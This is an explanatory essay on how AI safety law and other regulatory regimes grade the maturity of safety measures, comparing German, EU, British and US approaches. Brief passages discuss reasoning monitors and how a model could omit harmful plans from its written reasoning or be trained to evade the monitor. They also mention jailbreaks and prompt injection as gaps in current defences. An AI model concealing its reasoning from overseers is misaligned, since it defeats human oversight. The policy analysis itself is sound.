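# How AI safety law separates established from experimental safety measures

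## What makes a safety measure established or experimental

AI safety law requires developers of artificial intelligence to reduce the risk of serious harm from their models, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Developers have many ways to reduce these risks, but the evidence for them varies widely. Computer security specialists have used some for decades, while researchers proposed others only in the past few years and have tried them mostly in experiments. Legislators therefore have to decide which measures to make compulsory and what to do about the rest.

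A safety measure is established when practitioners accept it and evidence shows that it works in conditions like those in which it is used. It is experimental while nobody has shown that it works outside the laboratory or against determined attackers.

### Who must act, and with what

Most of these rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. In California, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has heavier duties. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a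 model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most capable models. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

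There are several kinds of safety measure. A safeguard is a technical measure that stops a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as a filter that blocks requests for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. Tests measure how large a risk is or how well a safeguard works. The best-known is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a safeguard fail. Security controls, such as a locked server room, protect the model from theft and tampering. Others are organisational procedures, such as a rule that a named executive must approve each release.

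Two measures at opposite ends of the scale illustrate the sorting problem. The first is access control on stored model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Access controls determine which employees and programs can read or copy the weights. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that a thief with the weights could bypass the developer's protections and use the model at a fraction of what it cost to train.

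The other measure is monitoring a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. A second program or a person reads those steps and raises an alarm or halts the model if they reveal a harmful plan. This works only if the written steps reflect what drives the model's behaviour. That is a much less familiar basis for a safety measure than a list of who may open a file.

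### Three forms of legal requirement

A legislator can write a safety duty in three ways, and the choice largely determines who must judge whether a technique is ready. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish the three by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes.

A technique rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, names the equipment or method that a firm must use. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives a duty to install a particular type of valve as a clear example. A result rule, or performance-based rule, sets an outcome, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions, and leaves the means to the firm. A process rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based, requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. American meat and poultry plants have had such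 a rule since 1996. Each plant must find the points in production where it can control contamination, choose its own limit for each point, and plan what to do when production breaches a limit.

For stored weights, a technique rule might require two employees to approve every copy. A result rule might require protection that an organised criminal group could not defeat. A process rule might require a written account of how the developer protects the weights. California enacted something close to this in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights. The section does not prescribe a particular technique or mention monitoring of written reasoning. However, a developer must describe how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing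 oversight mechanisms" during internal use, and could include such monitoring in that description.

Only a technique rule forces the legislator to judge a technique's maturity. A parliament that required reasoning monitors by statute would be deciding for every developer that the method works well enough to be compulsory. Under a result rule, the developer picks the method, and a regulator or court later checks whether the developer achieved the result. Under a process rule, the developer makes the first judgement, and auditors, regulators or courts review it. How much that judgement binds the developer depends on the drafting. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about compliance. Massachusetts was less strict with toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer describe its Toxic Use Reduction Act as requiring firms to draw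 up reduction plans but not to carry them out.

Rules that require a result still leave the legislator with part of the problem, because somebody has to measure the result. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts that a presidential order has required US federal agencies since the early 1990s to specify performance objectives instead of means "whenever feasible". Feasibility is difficult for AI safeguards because the measurement has to be reliable. An emissions limit depends on a gauge, while a rule for an AI safeguard depends on a test such as red-teaming, so the legislator has to judge whether the test is mature instead of whether the safeguard is.

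A result can also be defined too loosely to constrain anyone much. Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits signatories to "appropriate" mitigations that keep systemic risks "acceptable". But under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories therefore have largely a duty to plan rather than to reach a result, with the EU's AI Office as reviewer.

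Coglianese and Lazer also argue that result rules are likely to work when government can measure outcomes at reasonable cost, and technique rules when firms operate alike and the technology is stable. They see the strongest case for process rules where neither condition holds. Frontier developers are few and in some respects alike, but their technology changes from one model to the next. The most important outcome is the absence of a catastrophe, so a regulator has little to measure in an ordinary year.

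Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. They recommend starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding more specific rules over time. They think reporting duties could already be quite specific, while duties to test models should stay abstract for now and duties to secure model weights fall somewhere in between. They would prescribe a specific behaviour only where it clearly reduces the risk.

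### Accepted and effective

The word "established" covers two separate questions: whether practitioners widely accept a measure, and whether anyone has shown that it works. Legal systems that grade technical maturity, as German law does with its three levels, combine the two in different proportions. For AI, the answers often differ, and much of the evidence offered for a measure's effectiveness actually shows that practitioners accept it.

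Expert surveys are the clearest example of evidence that is useful for showing what informed people would support but doesn't measure whether risk falls. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the views of 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts perceived a broad range of them as effective and technically feasible, and three stood out: sharing reports of incidents and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three are ways to find or report danger, and none directly stops a model from doing harm.

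Experts can agree that developers should use a safety measure even when nobody knows how to carry it out well, as with red-teaming. Schuett and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that developers should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Their chapter also describes the science behind red-teaming as "more art than science" and finds that best practices do not yet exist.

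| | Good evidence that it works in conditions of use | Little such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted | Access controls on stored weights, against ordinary theft | Red-teaming, as proof that a model is safe |
| Rare, or not accepted as standard | Keeping weights on machines with no network connection, against remote theft | Monitoring written reasoning, as the safeguard on which a release depends |

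Each entry in the table pairs a measure with a use, because the same measure can be strong for one purpose and weak for another. A red team that breaks a safeguard proves that it has a weakness, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the safeguard is sound, since a better team might have succeeded. Access controls have a long record against ordinary intruders and careless staff, but there is less evidence that they work against the intelligence service of a large state. Keeping machines disconnected is an old way to guard secrets, but a company that sells access to its model over the internet cannot do this for the copy that serves its customers. A developer may well run a reasoning monitor as an extra precaution without making a release depend on it.

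A legislator who considers only acceptance will include every widely accepted measure, even the weak ones, and miss effective measures that are rare. California's statute touches on both acceptance and proof of effectiveness. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices" and how it uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". This section of the statute does not set a minimum level of effectiveness for mitigations.

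### Requiring a measure too early or too late

If legislators require a measure too early, they write a weak method into law. Suppose a statute required every frontier developer to monitor its models' written reasoning. Developers whose models reason in readable text could comply at once, and the public would hear that a monitor was in place. But if a model left its harmful plans out of the text, the monitor would find nothing, and the clean log would make the model appear safe. The statute would also force a developer whose model did not reason in words to change the model or break the law, even if the developer had a better safeguard.

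Coglianese and Lazer describe this second effect in environmental law. A mandate for one technology can remove the incentive to look for a better one. Firms that must install a particular pollution control may rely on it instead of changing their process to use fewer toxic chemicals. The Code of Practice offers some protection against this, because its signatories recognise that more efficient methods with equal or better safety outcomes merit "consideration for wider adoption".

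False reassurance can also develop slowly, as a once sensible method becomes outdated. Early in the twentieth century, the US Congress required continuous inspection of meat plants, and inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell. This suited some hazards but was a poor way to detect microbes, as Coglianese and Lazer note, so a carcass could pass inspection with undetected bacteria. The process rule for meat plants came only in 1996, and the law still required the older inspections when Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003.

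Delaying a legal requirement also harms people. Until a duty exists, protection depends on what a developer finds worth paying for, and private incentives overlap only partly with the public interest. For example, a developer has reason to guard its model's weights because they are a valuable asset, but it does not suffer all the harm from an attack that a thief later carries out with the model, and it cannot recall the stolen copy. If legislators had waited for conclusive proof that access controls stop every class of attacker, they would have left people exposed to the attackers those controls do stop.

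Chemical safety offers a rough parallel. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and US regulators adopted a national rule on managing hazardous chemical processes in 1992. Coglianese and Lazer do not attribute the gap to a lack of proof, but the case illustrates how long regulators can take to impose a duty even after a disaster. People disagree about which of the two errors does more harm.

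### Why AI measures are hard to sort

Test results are weaker evidence of future performance for an AI safety measure than for a pressure valve, because people who want to misuse a model look for ways around its defences. A good result against last year's attacks is therefore little evidence that a measure will stop next year's. Schuett and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, may persist despite extensive testing before release. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists limited defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, among the significant gaps in current tools.

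Access controls also face adaptive attackers, but defenders in every industry have fought those attackers for decades. Schuett and colleagues add that national security specialists have knowledge, some of it classified, that developers can use. Defenders have no such experience with reasoning monitors. A monitor's opponent might be a user, or the model itself if training rewards the model for results and penalises it for suspicious text.

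A safeguard that worked on one model may also fail on its successor. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, attribute this to how the technology works. Engineers can break conventional software into parts and check each one, but they cannot do this with most machine-learning systems. They have to test behaviour instead, and these tests predict poorly what a system will do in new situations. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of driverless cars, which still had unacceptable accidents after companies had logged over a million miles of evaluation. Pouget and Zuhdi also use this to explain why so many AI standards deal with governance and are vague about technique.

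Under the Code of Practice, evidence that a safety measure works can go out of date. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if, for example, their mitigations have become "materially less effective". Evidence for access controls remains largely valid when the model changes, because model weights need much the same protection whatever the model can do. It doesn't fully cover a model that works inside the developer's own network, because that model is a new kind of insider. A reasoning monitor may need new evidence for each model, because it depends on how that model writes and was trained.

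Developers hold most of that evidence. Schuett and colleagues observe that companies have proprietary information about what their models can do and how well their safety measures work, and employ most of the people able to interpret it. This is a reason to let developers choose their own methods, but equally a reason to distrust their choices, because firms in general, as Coglianese and Lazer say, have little motive to reveal what they know.

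Disclosure rules only partly close the gap. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. California requires developers to publish their frameworks but lets them make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. An outside specialist who gets permission can test a developer's access controls by attacking them with familiar methods. A reasoning monitor is harder to check from outside, because a developer can show users a summary of the model's reasoning and withhold the original.

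## The legal terms that grade maturity

A law can let developers choose a safety technique but still set how mature it must be. Legislators usually do this with a short phrase, such as "state of the art", and leave regulators and courts to decide which techniques meet it. That phrase is ambiguous because some texts use it for methods that most practitioners already accept, while others use it for the forefront of research. German law has an unusually clear scheme for distinguishing these levels of maturity, which grew out of a dispute over a nuclear reactor.

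### Three levels in German law

In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and an administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for so dangerous a technology. The question went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The court reasoned that rigid rules would hold back technical progress and safety, while authorities and courts could interpret an open phrase case by case as knowledge advanced.

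The judges compared three phrases that a legislator could use, and German lawyers have since treated them as a ladder.

The lowest level is generally accepted good practice. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, describes it as methods that are proven in the field and that most practitioners accept. An authority or court therefore only has to find out what most practitioners think. Published technical standards are useful evidence of that opinion, but a court can still question whether they reflect it. KAN cites a 1998 judgment that a German standard may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it. The Federal Constitutional Court saw a similar weakness in the whole level, because accepted practice lags behind developing technology.

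"State of the art" is the middle level. According to the court, it requires neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice, so an advanced method can qualify before most firms have adopted it. However, authorities and courts must then assess the technical facts themselves, which is harder than establishing the majority opinion. Later German regulations partly restored the role of field experience. KAN reports that the ordinances on hazardous substances and industrial safety define the state of the art as the stage that advanced processes, equipment or operating methods have reached. They refer in particular to comparable methods with a successful record in the field, which can come from a few leading firms.

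The highest standard is the state of science and technology, which the Atomic Energy Act uses. It requires no field experience. The applicant must take the precautions that current scientific knowledge calls for. KAN describes this as what is technically feasible at present, but the full German judgment is stricter. If engineers cannot yet build a precaution that science calls for, the authority must refuse the licence. The executive makes the assessment because the Federal Constitutional Court considered it better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Other courts have largely avoided deciding scientific questions. IPPNW, a physicians' anti-nuclear group, hosts a statement of claim about another nuclear plant, *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, which quotes an account of a 1985 ruling. In that ruling, the Federal Administrative Court held that judges should not replace the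 executive's view of a scientific dispute with their own.

Even this level does not require zero risk. The constitutional judges accepted that nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. They required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and applied this more strictly where the possible harm is graver.

Railway sleeper recycling shows how far apart the legal grades of maturity can be. Workers have to remove the metal baseplates that the rails rest on, which exposes them to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of toxic chemicals. According to KAN's *The state of the art for hazardous substances at the workplace*, the industry's customary method is to remove the plates by hand, in the open air or in partly enclosed areas. After labour inspectors intervened over breaches of the exposure limit, engineers developed telescopic arms that a worker controls from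 a ventilated cabin. These arms are now the state of the art. A fully automatic machine would expose workers least, but it did not qualify as the state of the art because no firm had used one in practice. An employer required to meet the state of the art therefore had to abandon the customary method but did not have to provide a fully automatic machine.

### Product safety and the British workplace

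The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines, sets three conditions for a technical solution to count as "state of the art". According to KAN, the solution must use the most effective technical means, those means must be available at a reasonable cost, and such solutions must be generally available on the market. What counts as reasonable depends on the total cost of the category of machinery and on how serious the harm would be. Under the guide, manufacturers do not have to adopt solutions still in development, but they must adopt a more effective solution once it becomes available at a reasonable cost.

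The guide relies on general availability much as the German ordinances rely on a field record. This condition suits machine guards, which any manufacturer can buy, better than AI safeguards, which a frontier developer may build for its own models and never sell. Such a safeguard could run successfully for years and still be unavailable to a competitor, who would then have no duty under the guide's test to match it.

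ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets a lower bar. Its 2019 edition, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note to the definition equates the term with what people in technology and medicine currently and generally accept as good practice, and adds that it "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution". This definition is close to the bottom rung of the German ladder, although it uses the middle rung's name.

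The Johner Institute uses encryption to illustrate the difference. Quantum encryption belongs to the state of science, the key lengths that Germany's federal cybersecurity office recommends are state of the art, and WEP, an early method of protecting wireless networks, is obsolete. A manufacturer has to compare the alternatives on clinical benefit, performance and safety together, and repeat the comparison, typically once a year. It does not have to copy every rival that does better in one respect. The institute notes that in machine learning a method can pass from the state of science to obsolescence within months.

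Manufacturers still argue with auditors about the phrase "state of the art", partly because the EU's two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests use it more than 20 times without defining it. Differences between translations add to the problem. The Johner Institute found that the German text in some places requires the "latest" state of the art where the English text requires only the "state of the art".

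Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses another term, "relevant good practice". British employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Good practice means the standards for controlling risk that the regulator has judged to satisfy this duty when an employer applies them properly to the case in hand. These standards can come from official codes, standards bodies or an industry's own guidance. A common practice therefore counts only if the regulator recognises it. An employer in a new field where no good practice exists must still assess the risk from first principles and add precautions until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

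### Scoring a security measure

Under all of these tests, someone must still decide whether a particular method qualifies. German computer security specialists have tried to make that decision systematic. The German IT Security Act of 2015 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to protect their systems to the state of the art, and the EU's data protection law also uses the term. Neither law defines it in detail, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*. The industry association TeleTrusT therefore wrote a guideline, whose English version it publishes in cooperation with ENISA.

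In the 2023 edition, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) define the state of the art as the best performance available on the market for achieving the legal security objective. They place each technical measure on the German ladder by the following method:

1. A contributor describes the measure in a standard template, which contains questions on two subjects: how far experts recognise the measure, and how far it has proved itself in practice.
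2. Each question has three possible answers, which correspond to the three levels of maturity. Every answer needs a justification.
3. The answers earn points, and the assessors average them for each subject.
4. The two averages fix the measure's place on a chart. Proof in practice runs along the horizontal axis and recognition up the vertical one.
5. Security experts evaluate the contribution anonymously, and a panel discusses the results. It either accepts the entry or rejects it with reasons, in which case the contributor can revise it and try again.

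Suppose, for example, that recognition and proof in practice each have two questions, and that the three possible answers to each question earn one, two or three points. A new measure scores three and two for recognition but one and one for proof in practice, so its averages are 2.5 and 1. It sits high on the chart because experts think well of it, and far to the left because hardly anyone has used it. The guideline would class it as research however high its recognition score was.

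As a measure matures, it becomes state of the art when it enters the market, then generally accepted practice as its use spreads and standards bodies describe it. Bartels and colleagues admit that the boundary between these two levels is blurred. If attackers have broken a measure or its maker no longer supports it, experts stop recognising it and companies should stop using it, even if it is still on sale. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), an earlier German edition, described the progression through the three levels but did not list this final loss of recognition as a stage.

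UNINET, an Austrian consultancy that contributes to the guideline, applies the method to three measures in its April 2025 slides, *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte*. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and software that detects attacks on individual computers both reach the state of the art. In an example that UNINET constructed, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers does not yet reach it.

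The scores are better evidence of how the industry regards a measure than of how well it works. Bartels and colleagues assume that each measure suits its purpose, without checking individual cases. They also leave out cost, because it depends on each company's needs. Many contributors work for firms that sell security products or advice, so they are judging a market in which their employers compete. The market-entry rule is also lenient, since a launch shows little more than that a supplier was ready to sell. Elsewhere in the guideline, Bartels and colleagues expect a state-of-the-art product to have passed tests in practice, so a careful reader would want evidence of those tests as well as a launch.

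The guideline isn't legally binding, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that auditors, purchasers and supervisors often refer to it. TeleTrusT aims to revise it every two years, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) describes the latest edition as completely revised and expanded.

### One phrase with two meanings in EU AI rules

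The EU's AI Act uses the language of product safety. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to meet its requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act does not define this phrase, but a note in ISO 14971, a medical-device standard, uses it as another name for accepted good practice. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, as KAN quotes it, uses almost the same words for what harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a product a presumption of compliance, should reflect. The phrase in the Act therefore most naturally refers to practice that specialists already accept. A court could still read it more strictly, because ISO 14971 does not bind anyone who interprets the Act.

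The Code of Practice published by the European Commission covers a different group, the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its glossary defines "state of the art" differently. The glossary defines "best practice" as what those providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It also mentions "more innovative" methods beyond the state of the art but gives them no separate name. EU law on industrial emissions has a separate term, "emerging techniques", for promising methods that industry has not yet developed commercially.

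The German ordinances and the Code give different names to the same stage of a method's development. A method that has worked outside the laboratory for several leading firms is state of the art under the German ordinances. If the other providers also accept it as the best available, it is best practice under the Code. A method that researchers have just shown to be promising is the state of science in German terms, and may be state of the art under the Code.

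UNINET classes multi-factor authentication as state of the art, while the Code lists it among general security measures, alongside strong passwords and software updates. A developer that relied on it could truthfully claim to use the state of the art in the German sense but not in the Code's, because the technique is not at the forefront of research.

The Code also changes who judges a measure's maturity. Best practice depends on the opinion of the regulated companies, and there may be only a few of them. If they all settled on a weak method, it would arguably become best practice. The glossary does not name a body to decide what is at the forefront. In practice, each signatory judges first, and the AI Office can question that judgement because signatories must keep a record of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure if they rely on it to adhere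 to the Code.

Neither definition requires a record of success in the field. The Code instead relies on testing, and signatories must assess how well their safety mitigations work, including under attack. The more their decision about acceptable risk depends on a mitigation, the more thorough the assessment must be. They must consider whether the mitigation works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. A developer can therefore meet the Code with a method that has no track record, as long as its own tests support the method. Under the German ordinances, the developer would also want to point to a comparable method that had worked elsewhere.

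A company that sells both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it may have to satisfy both meanings at once, with a different argument for each. Ten years of trouble-free use would support a claim that a practice is generally acknowledged, but would give the AI Office little evidence about whether a better method had appeared since. A strong new research paper could help show that a better method exists, but would be little evidence that the method is generally acknowledged. The company would be wise to define the phrase or avoid it in contracts with customers or suppliers.

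### When a less advanced method is enough

The Code's safety duties mostly depend on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. On its own, this definition would let a signatory stop at best practice whenever that was enough for the purpose.

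Recital (a), in the chapter's introduction, raises the expectation by having Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with a less advanced method. The Code gives this phrase its own meaning, which points Signatories to the forefront of research.

The exception is easiest to use for a model that lacks the dangerous ability. If a simple, well-understood test shows clearly enough that a model knows far too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, the developer does not need a more sophisticated test or a novel safeguard against that risk. The exception is much harder to use for a model that has the ability and depends on a safeguard to contain it. Even if a filter has blocked every attack so far, the developer can hardly claim to have conclusively ruled out the risk.

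This puts a heavier burden of proof on older methods than on newer ones. A developer relying on a familiar safeguard alone must exclude the risk, whereas one using a forefront method must show that it is suitable and necessary. Taken to an extreme, this would reward developers for replacing a safeguard that has known weaknesses with one whose weaknesses nobody has looked for yet. But the words "at least" in the Code allow a developer to keep the older safeguard and add the new one, and the Code requires both to be tested under attack.

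The recital describes only what appropriate measures will "often" require, and it guides interpretation of the commitments without adding one. The Code's commitments and appendices set stricter requirements for assessing models and their safeguards than for the safeguards themselves. Signatories commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework, and must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's full abilities and to check whether mitigations work.

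### A reasoning monitor on each scale

A hypothetical developer wants to justify releasing a model by citing a program that monitors the model's written reasoning. In this example, several research groups have had good results with such monitors in experiments and a few developers run them as an extra precaution, but no supplier sells one with a record of stopping real incidents.

| Scale | What the monitor would have to show | Likely result |
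|---|---|---|
| German law: generally accepted good practice | Success in the field and acceptance by most practitioners | Fails |
| German law: state of the art, as the court described it in 1978 | An advanced method, even without general recognition or practical confirmation | May pass |
| German law: state of the art, as later ordinances define it | An advanced method, ideally with comparable methods proven in the field | Probably fails |
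| German law: state of science and technology | That current science calls for it as a precaution | Depends on the scientific assessment |
| EU machinery guide | Most effective means, reasonable cost, general availability | Fails on availability |
| ISO 14971 | General acceptance as good practice | Fails |
| British relevant good practice | Recognition by the regulator | Fails until the regulator recognises it |
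| TeleTrusT guideline | Recognition by experts and proof in practice | Research stage |
| EU Code of Practice | A place at the forefront, beyond best practice | May pass as state of the art |

The machinery guide and ISO 14971 were not written for AI models, and the British regulator's term applies to workplace safety, so these results show how demanding each test is, not what anyone is legally required to do. The monitor fails most of the tests that require acceptance or a track record because it is new, and it may pass the Code's test for the same reason.

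Some of the results could change without new evidence that monitors work. If a supplier launched a monitoring product, the technique would move from research to the state of the art under the guideline's market-entry rule. If every provider of the riskiest models accepted monitors as the best method, monitors would become best practice under the Code, and a signatory that wanted to meet the state of the art would need a more advanced method.

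Even if the monitor passed the Code's "state of the art" test, the developer would still have to show that the monitor made the risk from this particular model acceptable before releasing it. The phrase describes only the monitor's standing in the field. A customer who knew the phrase from medical devices might assume that somebody had already shown the risk to be acceptable.

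## How other industries decide that a measure is ready to be required

The meaning of a phrase such as "state of the art" remains largely unclear until a regulator applies it to a real device and a court reviews the result. American regulators and courts have long done this under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which limits pollution from factories and power plants, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which governs safety equipment in cars. Companies have argued under both laws that regulators acted before a technology was ready, and courts have sometimes agreed in part.

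### Systems that are "adequately demonstrated"

Under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can set an emission limit only after deciding that at least one technique for meeting it is ready. EPA first chooses the best system of emission reduction that, taking cost into account, it determines has been "adequately demonstrated". It then works out how low emissions can go with that system and makes that figure the legal limit. Companies may meet the limit by any means.

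One of the first limits EPA issued, in December 1971, allowed new cement plants to emit no more than 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed to the kiln. Manufacturers objected that a system was not adequately demonstrated unless an existing plant could already meet the limit. The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Because the limits applied to plants that nobody had built yet, EPA could rely on fair projections for them. The Senate's report on the law had said that the technology need not be in routine use anywhere, while the House's report had excluded "purely theoretical or experimental" means.

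EPA therefore has some freedom to predict, but the judges required it to start from existing technology and make reasonable assumptions, and they ruled out a "crystal ball" inquiry. They also held that EPA has less freedom when the lead time, the period before the technology has to be available, is shorter. The cement limits applied to new plants at once, so EPA had less room to project than if they had taken effect a year or two later.

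EPA still lost the first round because of how it had handled its tests. It had measured emissions at a plant in Pennsylvania and another in Oregon, but manufacturers received the details only in April 1972, four months after the final rule. An engineer, Ralph Striker, then recalculated one of the Pennsylvania results. EPA had reported 0.202 pounds per ton, comfortably within the limit, but Striker calculated about 0.404, well over it. EPA added his analysis to the file but did not respond to it.

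The D.C. Circuit sent the cement rule back to EPA. The court said that an agency could not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knew, and that it had to answer criticism that might change the result. EPA's lawyers argued on appeal that the tests had not been the main basis for the limit, but the judges would not let them substitute that argument for the agency's published reasons. EPA then reconsidered the disputed points, and the court upheld the cement standards in 1975, according to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

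An AI regulator could easily repeat EPA's mistake if it relied on one developer's confidential red-teaming to justify requiring a safeguard. Other developers would have no way to find an error like the one Striker alleged.

### How much one plant can prove

In *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), decided ten weeks after the cement ruling, another D.C. Circuit panel considered emission limits for sulphuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers. It held that the pollution-control system must be adequately demonstrated, which means "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient" and neither exorbitantly expensive for industry nor excessively harmful to the environment. The limit must be achievable with that system, even if no plant already achieves it routinely.

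For most acid plants, EPA relied on dual absorption, a process that passes the exhaust gas through a second round of conversion to capture more sulphur dioxide. European companies used it widely, but only one American plant did when EPA ran its tests. EPA set the limit at 4.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid, while companies wanted about 6.5.

The judges went through the evidence for 4.0 piece by piece:

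- EPA's own tests at the American plant found less than 2.0 pounds. The judges gave them almost no weight because the plant was running at about 52% of capacity, and EPA's rules required compliance tests at full production.
- Three European plants reportedly averaged less than 3.0 pounds. The judges discounted these too, because the literature did not report how hard the plants were running.
- The plant's owner had kept its own records. Near full capacity, it had recorded 2.7, 3.5 and 4.0 pounds on three occasions, but the average of 19 readings was about 4.6.

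The court found the owner's records persuasive and upheld the limit. The only American plant had exceeded the limit on average but had met it several times at full load, and Congress wanted new plants controlled as far as practicable. The companies had also conceded that dual absorption was the right technology and disputed only the numerical limit.

Plants that make acid from refinery waste and other recycled material produce gas that is harder to treat, and nothing in the record showed that dual absorption would work on it. EPA had to rely instead on a chemical scrubber that one recycling plant in New Jersey had installed. Two days of tests near full capacity measured emissions of 2.59 and 2.85 pounds, and the D.C. Circuit accepted these results as proof that the limit was achievable.

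The scrubber produced up to 52 pounds of liquid waste per ton of acid, or nearly 20 tons a day at a large plant, but EPA had said little more than that operators would have to consider disposal. The court told EPA to consider whether this waste did more harm than the pollution the scrubber prevented. It also told EPA to consider the sludge from scrubbers on coal-fired boilers, although it accepted that those scrubbers were adequately demonstrated. The installed boiler scrubber had come close to the limit without reaching it, but the court also relied on prototype tests and manufacturers' guarantees.

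A single installation can support a national rule if somebody has tested it under full load, but many good results from easy conditions, such as a plant running at half capacity, may not support one at all. The AI equivalent of those easy conditions is testing a safeguard only against unskilled attackers or for only a few hours.

### Carbon capture and the 2024 power-plant rule

The hardest recent test of section 111 concerns carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust so that operators can store it underground. EPA issued its final rule in April 2024 (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*). For coal plants that would keep running long term, and for new gas plants that run most of the time, it based the limits on capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide by January 2032. Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme,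 notes that a plant could use any fuel or technology that met its emission rate. However, it is hard to see what else would have cut a coal plant's emissions by that much.

Three North American projects were central to the argument that carbon capture was ready: Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan, a small project at Plant Barry in Alabama, and Petra Nova in Texas. CATF (2025), an environmental group that supports the rule, says Plant Barry's success let the supplier build the much larger system at Petra Nova, which treated exhaust equivalent to 240 megawatts of generation. Petra Nova ran from January 2017 to September 2020 and captured 83% of the carbon dioxide its operators had planned to capture. The figure rose from 72% in 2017 to 95% in 2019 as they fixed technical faults. The project sold its carbon dioxide for oil extraction and stopped when oil prices fell, but later restarted.

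These percentages are shares of a planned volume, not of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust. They show that the system became more reliable, but they don't by themselves establish 90% capture over several years. A supporter can point out that the faults were fixable and the shutdown was commercial. An opponent can reply that the flagship project fell short of its plan even in its best full year and could not keep operating when the price of oil dropped.

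Opponents of the rule mostly argued about scale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, told EPA that 90% capture was "not adequately demonstrated at scale" and that plants could not achieve the limits. The Iowa Attorney General (2025), writing with other opposing states, added that the cost was unreasonable. A capture unit needs pipelines and storage sites, so one working plant does not prove that dozens could operate by 2032.

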